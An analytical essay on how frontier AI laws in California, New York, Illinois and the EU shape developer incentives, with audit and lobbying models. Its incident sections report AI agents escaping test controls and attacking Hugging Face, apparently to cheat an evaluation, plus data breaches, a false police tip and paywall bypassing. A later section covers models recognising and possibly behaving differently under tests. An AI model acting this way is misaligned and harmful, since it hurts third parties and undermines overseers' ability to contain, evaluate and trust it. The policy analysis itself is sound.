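| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | AI Office can test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

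Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the California penalty, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the New York penalties. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, whereas the EU could fine it up to $300 million. If skipping a promised test let such a company release a model a week earlier, the state penalty alone would probably not stop it, though damage to its reputation might.

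### Developers that write their own rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The legislature moved first by listing ten topics that the framework must cover, but it set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer then writes the standard and decides how well to meet it. In the notation of the two-level model, the developer chooses part of the rule θ as well as its behaviour ω.

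The audit example shows what this can do. Suppose the developer promises an effort of s and pays a fine only for falling short of its promise. If promises brought it nothing, it would promise nothing, make no effort and never break the law. But suppose customers and investors value promises, so that each unit promised is worth 4 to the developer. Its total cost is then

L = 5x² + 20q(s − x) − 4s,

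where x is its actual effort, which is no greater than s, and q is the audit rate.

| Audit rate | Promised effort | Actual effort | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each extra unit of promise earns the developer 4 and adds an expected fine of 20q, where q is the audit rate. If q is below 0.2, the developer promises the maximum and pays the fines for falling short. If q is above 0.2, it promises only what it intends to do. It then sets both its promise and its effort, x, at 0.4, where the marginal cost of effort, 10x, equals the reward of 4. Raising the audit rate further has no effect because the developer is already keeping its promise.

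The regulator's best audit rate is now 0.2, which gives it a loss of 22, compared with 21 when it sets the standard itself. If the public valued promises half as much, effort would never exceed 0.2 and the regulator's lowest loss would be 25. So how well a law like this works depends largely on how much the public values safety promises. Even from a perfect compliance record, the regulator could not tell how much more the developer could have done.

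The commitment problem also affects developers, because they can change a promise after making it. SB 53 lets a company modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a safeguard turns out to be expensive just before a release, the company can drop it from the framework, and the public may not find out until a month later.

The first public dispute about a framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not keeping to the framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the rule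 it was accused of breaking, it could also say what it had meant by it.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025, while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The change resembles the example, in which developers promise less once a broken promise can cost them money, but competition could explain it without the law. The policy was not the document Anthropic had written to comply with SB 53, and the company argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Competition could also explain why OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk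 model without comparable ones.

### Who signed the European code

Developers also had a choice in Europe, and their decisions varied. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

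Economists sometimes recommend offering companies a choice of terms, because a company's choice can reveal its costs. By that reasoning, xAI's partial signature is the most informative response. The company accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright and transparency chapters, so it presumably expected those two to cost it more. That might mean it already met the safety requirements, or that it did not expect anyone to check.

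Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. Complying with any one of the chapters might have been too expensive, or Meta might have hoped that a public refusal would lead to a lighter code later. That hope could lead a non-myopic developer to refuse terms it could easily meet. The signatures are not strong evidence of good conduct, since companies signed a year before the AI Office could fine anyone.

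### Incidents and who heard about them

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test environment. They ran on experimental models and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and promised more isolated test environments and better monitoring.

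Other people learned of incidents even later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, news organisations reported that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another had bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. All these cases appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit groups filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

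California's investigation provides the best evidence of how much the public was missing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators. The public therefore knew of at most about a third of them. The totals don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and some may have been trivial.

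SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these incidents. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they did so by deception and whether they increased catastrophic risk enough to meet the definition.

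The duty to report also covers only models above the compute threshold. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents with other models. By contrast, the EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. But the Act is mainly about models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far this requirement covers an experimental model that escapes during a test.

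Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the attack under SB 53, because the Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential and California's public records law does not apply to them. The office will publish anonymised annual totals from 2027. The state may therefore know much more than the public, although the attorney general still had to issue subpoenas in this case.

A company can report only the incidents it notices. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the Illinois law's 72-hour deadline runs from when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. If two developers each have 100 incidents a year, but one notices 80 and the other notices 20, and both report honestly, the more watchful company will report four times as many incidents and look more dangerous.

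A regulator that tightened its rules in response to reported incidents would therefore give developers a reason to monitor their systems less. It could avoid this by also checking how well developers monitor, for example by staging a harmless escape and timing how long the developer takes to notice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes testimony to Congress in which the evaluation group METR said that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or rely on written instructions to restrain them.

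### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the first major enforcement action by a state against a frontier developer over safety. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Their letter mentions possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

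The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and its public nuisance law (section 3494 of the Civil Code) as the lawsuit's stated legal basis, not SB 53. SB 53 is a separate chapter of the Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 22757.10. It could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

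The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The older laws have lower penalties but cover more. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He would have to prove 200 violations against each of them to reach a combined $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But he can also ask the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the violations, and he does not have to show that an incident meets SB 53's narrow definition.

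A model of SB 53 alone would therefore misjudge OpenAI's incentives. The company's best response depends on every law a state can use against it, including laws much older than AI, and on the permissions it needs. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI needed California not to block its restructuring. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that Bonta used the occasion to secure a concession that safety would be prioritised. A government has more influence when a company is waiting for its approval than when the government has to prove a violation afterwards.

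The case may also change what companies are willing to admit. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents, and the state then cited that number in its complaint against the company. The nonprofit groups' complaint quotes executives' estimates of the risk from AI and a warning that Anthropic gave investors about the scale of a possible catastrophe. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should put less in writing. This would be a form of the ratchet effect in which companies hide incidents rather than how cheaply they can make a model safe.

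Hiding incidents has risks too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Developers will have a reason to be open if courts punish concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves, but not if a company that admits 80 incidents fares worse than one that admits none.

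### Europe's requests and Illinois's auditors

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk received additional questions about testing and safeguards. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

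The AI Office can check the answers better than California can. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on developers. It also has an evaluation unit of 36 people. If six frontier developers each released four models a year, the unit could spend one and a half person-years on each model. That might be enough to repeat the most important tests, if the staff did nothing else and the developers provided access promptly. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether developers have changed their behaviour in response.

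Illinois will rely on auditors instead. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send the report to the state. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Under the same arrangement in Gujarat, auditors concealed about two-thirds of violations. Illinois could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random and paying them from the fees the law already lets it charge developers to cover its costs. It might need new powers to do so.

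The Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a modest framework could pass easily. An audit could catch a developer that promised an effort of 1 and delivered 0.2, but not one that promised 0.4 and delivered it.

### When the model recognises the test

Even an honest developer with a competent auditor may not know how its model will behave in use. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face's investigation suggested that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, the agents were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to want. The two-level model cannot represent this because it assumes that the developer controls its own behaviour.

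A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to do something harmful.

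A regulator can therefore conclude much less from a good result. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 cases and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. If suspicion might change its behaviour, only the 40 cases in which it stated no suspicion are useful, and the limit rises to 7.2%. Even this assumes that the model stated every suspicion it had and that the 40 cases resemble ordinary use.

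A model can recognise a possible test without changing its behaviour, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved well only because it recognised one. To find out, researchers can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see what changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests, so recognition can affect behaviour. Researchers can also build tests from records of real work, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

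A language model can learn about AI evaluations from its training text, and may identify a scenario as a likely test simply because it looks artificial. A model's recognition of a test is therefore not evidence that its developer cheated as Volkswagen did, and a developer could honestly publish a misleadingly good result. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

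Penalties for lying would do little about this problem, because it can occur without anyone lying. A regulator would learn more by comparing test results with developers' records of how their models behave in actual use.

### Evidence for later rules

Supporters of disclosure laws see them partly as a way to learn what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

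California's law includes a simple outer loop for this purpose. From 2027, one state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, while the Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents and the attorney general reports on whistleblowers' disclosures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well, but some now work for companies the law regulates.

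The main objection is that companies choose much of what they disclose. They decide which risks to measure and where to set thresholds, and they can redact trade secrets and security details. A regulator that relied only on these disclosures would learn most about the risks companies were comfortable discussing.

Economists have an argument for why this might matter less than it seems. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if buyers know a seller has information and can verify whatever it reveals, they will treat silence as bad news. The seller with the best news therefore discloses it, which makes the remaining sellers' silence look worse, and this repeats until nearly all of them have disclosed.

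This reasoning works fairly well for safety frameworks and test reports. SB 53 lists what they must cover, so anyone can see that a company has left out a topic or redacted a result, and can ask why. The reasoning works badly for incidents, because outsiders don't know how many there were. Before the investigation, readers of OpenAI's public disclosures could not have known that dozens of other incidents were missing. Whistleblowers could partly fill this gap, and all three state laws and the EU offer them some protection or a reporting channel.

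The record is also hard to use for designing better rules because it covers only how developers respond to existing ones. Comparing states with different laws probably won't solve this, since a developer that sells the same model everywhere is likely to follow the strictest rule in every state. If it reports every incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York and Illinois, California cannot learn what its own 15-day deadline would have achieved.

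Changes over time should be more useful. Once Illinois's audits begin in 2028, researchers could compare the incidents that companies report before and after. An increase could mean that models had become more dangerous, or that companies had started to report more honestly, as the auditors in Gujarat did. To tell which, the auditors would need access to the developers' own records of what their agents did, including records from before the audits.

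## How developers influence the rules

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before they passed it, and New York's legislators passed one in 2025 but dropped it the next year, before it took effect. Technology companies or their trade groups lobbied on both the California and New York laws. The two-level model leaves out lobbying because it assumes that the regulator alone chooses the rule and the developer only responds to it.

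### A model in which companies move first

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) analyses how industries win protection from imports. Each industry's lobby first offers the government political contributions that depend on the policy it adopts. The government then chooses the policy it prefers, considering both the contributions and voters' welfare. The lobbies are therefore the leaders and the government is the follower. An AI developer in this position would offer support before the government sets the rule and choose its safety effort afterwards.

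In the audit example, the developer responds to an audit rate of q with an effort of 2q, which gives it a total cost of 20q − 20q². Suppose the government cares a times as much about the public's loss, J, as about a contribution of the same size. The developer will pay for a lower audit rate as long as the reduction is worth more to it than the government wants in return. The government therefore ends up at the rate that minimises

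a(30 − 60q + 100q²) + (20q − 20q²),

which is

q = (60a − 20)/(200a − 40)

if a is more than one third, and zero otherwise.

| Weight on the public's loss | Audit rate | Effort | Public's loss | Developer's cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 0.30 | 0.60 | 21.0 | 4.20 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 21.3 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 22.8 | 2.78 | 0.89 |
| a = 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 3.00 |

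The contribution is just large enough to make up for the harm the government accepts, so a little leniency is cheap. If the audit rate falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the public's loss rises by only 0.01, while the developer saves about 0.08. Even a government that cares a great deal about the public will therefore audit somewhat less.

How far the government yields to lobbying depends on a, the weight it gives welfare relative to contributions. Economists who fitted the model to 1983 data on US trade protection were surprised to find that the government weighted welfare many times as heavily as contributions. If a were 50, the audit rate would be 0.299, and lobbying would have little effect.

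An opposing lobby can cancel part of the effect. Suppose a safety group bore the public's entire loss and could lobby as effectively as the developer. The loss would then have a weight of a + 1, and with a = 0.5 the audit rate would be 0.27 instead of 0.17. In practice, the harm from AI would fall on many people who each have little reason to pay a lobbyist, while the savings would go to a few companies. Bombardini's *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* adapts the model so that individual firms decide whether to lobby, which suits frontier developers better than a single lobby for the whole industry.

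Song (2008) objects in *Protection for Sale* that the original model gives lobbies full power to set the agenda and ignores how legislatures work. An AI bill passes through several committees and then goes to a governor, and companies can ask for changes at each step. They can also offer technical advice or threaten to leave the state, which contribution records don't show. One way to look for companies' influence is to compare successive versions of a bill with what they asked for.

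### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

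Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted companies to decide what went into their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies had a plan and were honest about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes on behalf of a group that supported the bill. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with SB 53.

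| Provision | Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state agency for frontier models | Remove | Removed, some powers moved | None |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Remove | Narrowed | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Quality of the safety plan affects liability | Add | Added | None |

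Wiener turned down some of Anthropic's requests in 2024, but SB 53 later granted several of them. The law left out the liability provision that Anthropic had asked legislators to add, so it was lighter on liability than the company had proposed.

A match between a developer's request and a provision does not prove that the request caused the provision, because many others also wanted SB 1047 narrowed or stopped. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

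Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold, so it also leaves out smaller models, and it places most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. His objection about smaller models therefore does not explain very well why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. A clearer difference is that SB 53 demands less of the companies it covers. He also noted in the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

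### What disappeared before the laws took effect

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. In September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Their list is more direct evidence of influence than a similarity between a letter and a law. The opponents were mostly trade groups. One of them, TechNet, represents Google, according to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks companies' positions on AI laws.

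New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. She signed the original in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

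| | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, passed | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Annual from 2030 | None | Annual | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | None | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who manage safety risks | Employees and contractors | None specific to AI |
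| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

California's legislators also took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Developers would have had to report every theft of a model's weights, but legislators limited this to cases where somebody died or was hurt. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders have trouble tracing who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that in November 2025 Wiener himself could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

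The smaller penalty may matter as much as the missing audits. If the legislature in the audit example cut the developer's fine to a tenth, from 20q(1−x) to 2q(1−x), the developer would make a tenth of the effort at any audit rate. The regulator's lowest possible loss would then be 29.9, compared with 21 before the cut and 30 without audits. A company that had won this cut would have little reason to lobby the agency over how often it audits. Real companies must also consider their reputations and the penalties in other laws, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

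In negotiations with Hochul, New York's legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new office with the power to write further rules. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, said they had resisted an attempt by technology investors and companies to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us". But the sponsors lost the release ban and a test that covered developers based on how much they spent on compute. The test that replaced it is based on revenue, so it leaves out a well-funded developer with few sales.

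The deadline provides a rare check on a company's claims about a rule's burden. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people handling an incident than to help. New York kept the deadline, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the law Hochul signed, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Either the deadline was less of a burden than Anthropic had suggested, or the company accepted it for the sake of the rest of the law. If the legislature had dropped the deadline because of Anthropic's 2024 letter, it would not have learned that companies could accept it.

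CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception because it kept its audit requirement after California and New York had both given up theirs. Companies that win a concession in some states therefore do not always win it in others.

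### Postponing rules and overriding them

Companies can also gain by delaying a rule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The first group, which covers uses such as hiring, would otherwise have applied from August 2026. European companies had campaigned for a delay, and the European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

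The postponement is weak evidence that frontier developers influenced the rules, because it mainly helps companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. The delay may still weaken the EU's commitment to its other deadlines, because a company that had prepared for August 2026 spent its money 16 months earlier than it had to and has a reason to wait next time.

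In the United States, the largest dispute has been over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI and Meta supported preemption in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive argued against it, although the company later said a federal framework would be better than a patchwork of state rules.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year pause on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override laws it considered burdensome.

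None of these steps had produced a federal replacement for the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state law on an emerging technology without putting a federal rule in its place. Supporters of preemption therefore have to offer federal rules in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal rules for frontier models with preemption of state ones, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

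The White House has not always followed the industry's preference for light rules. CSIS says that in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, officials considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. The executive order that followed in June made the review voluntary. That month, the government also barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

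### Playing one regulator off against another

The two-level model has one regulator, but a frontier developer answers to several and can use its commitments to one to seek lighter treatment from another. On 11 August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code.

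Letting OpenAI meet SB 53 through the EU code and federal agreements would have left California's residents with much less information. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds points out that SB 53 requires public disclosure, while the EU code treats it largely as optional. The federal agreements were voluntary and covered particular tests.

California granted only a small part of the request. Under SB 53, a developer can report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the state has approved that rule as at least roughly as strict. Signing the EU code does not qualify a developer for this option. The letter also makes the list of the code's signatories harder to interpret. If a company signs partly because it hopes to avoid a rule in California, its signature is weaker evidence of how burdensome it finds the European rule.

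The audit example shows why a developer might support a binding law that it would otherwise oppose. Suppose a state might adopt an audit rate of 0.3, which would cost the developer 4.2. A federal law with a rate of 0.15 would override the state's and cost the developer 2.55. If nothing else would stop the state, the developer expects to gain from the federal law if it thinks the state is more than 61% likely to act. A voluntary standard, such as the limit on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, could serve the same purpose if legislators decided that it made a law unnecessary.

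OpenAI's support for federal rules fits this pattern but does not prove that it has this motive. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the reasonable ground that the federal government had the expertise to deal with national-security risks such as biological weapons. In June 2026, the company published its own federal plan, which would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress adopted such a plan, the concessions that companies had won in California and New York could become the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accordingly argues that Congress should override state laws only narrowly, and only if the federal framework is strong.

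A company can also threaten to withhold its product. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "simply not release models in California". In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. That dispute was largely about whether Meta could train on Europeans' data, so it is an imperfect guide to how developers would respond to safety rules.

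Such a threat is believable only if leaving costs the company less than complying. In the audit example, the developer pays 4.2 under the best rule, so it would leave only if it earned less than 4.2 in that market. California has one of the largest economies in the world, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. A small country would have more reason to worry, particularly if its own businesses depended on the models.

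### When companies have a point

Some of the changes companies ask for correct mistakes, which makes a law more workable without necessarily weakening it. SB 1047 originally required developers to specify, before training a model, which tests they would later run on it. Anthropic replied that training can take months and that nobody could list every test in advance. Wiener changed the bill so that developers had to record the tests before release. Anthropic also pointed out that some wording might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until it had already been tested.

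Legislators may find it hard to tell whether a change corrects a bill or just concedes something to the company, because they rely on the company for the knowledge they would need to judge. In its August letter, Anthropic told Newsom that AI companies were better placed than most to work out which safety practices are effective. This is probably true, but it also makes it easier for the companies to exaggerate what a practice costs.

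Competitors can help a regulator judge a developer's warnings, since they know roughly what a rule would cost and do not always want the same outcome. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that the bill was likely to be "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Newsom could therefore compare the other developers' warnings with Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

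A company may support a rule because it already does what the rule requires. Anthropic had a safety plan of the kind SB 1047 called for, so the requirement would have been easier for it to meet than for a rival without one. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) supported a binding California bill on children's use of chatbots in August 2026, saying the bill built on measures the company had long backed. Such rules can still be useful because they force less careful companies to catch up and make it harder for the others to drop a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. But they provide little information about how much more the supporters could do.

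### Election spending in 2026

The AI industry tried to influence the makeup of Congress in the midterm elections by funding political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of groups backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed candidates who favoured strict state laws on AI. Public First supported candidates who wanted more safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated group in February 2026.

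The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. He lost in June, but one defeat cannot show how much the spending mattered.

The industry did badly in the November elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the groups funded by AI and cryptocurrency companies together. Their overall record of wins is misleading because most of the races they entered were in safe seats. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, and they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,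 reports that most of the Republicans AI groups backed also lost.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that groups favouring AI safety did well in the 2026 midterms. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more weight to anger about data centres, a separate issue from the safety of frontier models.

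Money can influence legislators even if nobody spends it. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a lobby offers the government a payment for each possible policy, and the government responds to these offers even though most are never paid. Leading the Future reported $34 million in cash in the last weeks of the campaign. A legislator who has seen what happened to Bores may think about that money before sponsoring an AI bill. But Bores told Sledge that the spending drew attention to AI as an issue, and the November results gave other candidates less reason to fear such spending.

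### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is a revised bill from Trahan, who six months earlier had helped write the draft that combined federal rules with preemption. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before companies release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

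These proposals go well beyond anything the states have passed, and they would be hard to explain if developers controlled the agenda. But SB 1047 was also strict when Wiener introduced it, and SB 53 kept its audit requirement until shortly before the final vote. A better test of developers' influence will be how these drafts compare with whatever bill reaches President Trump. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would give companies time to ask for a delay.
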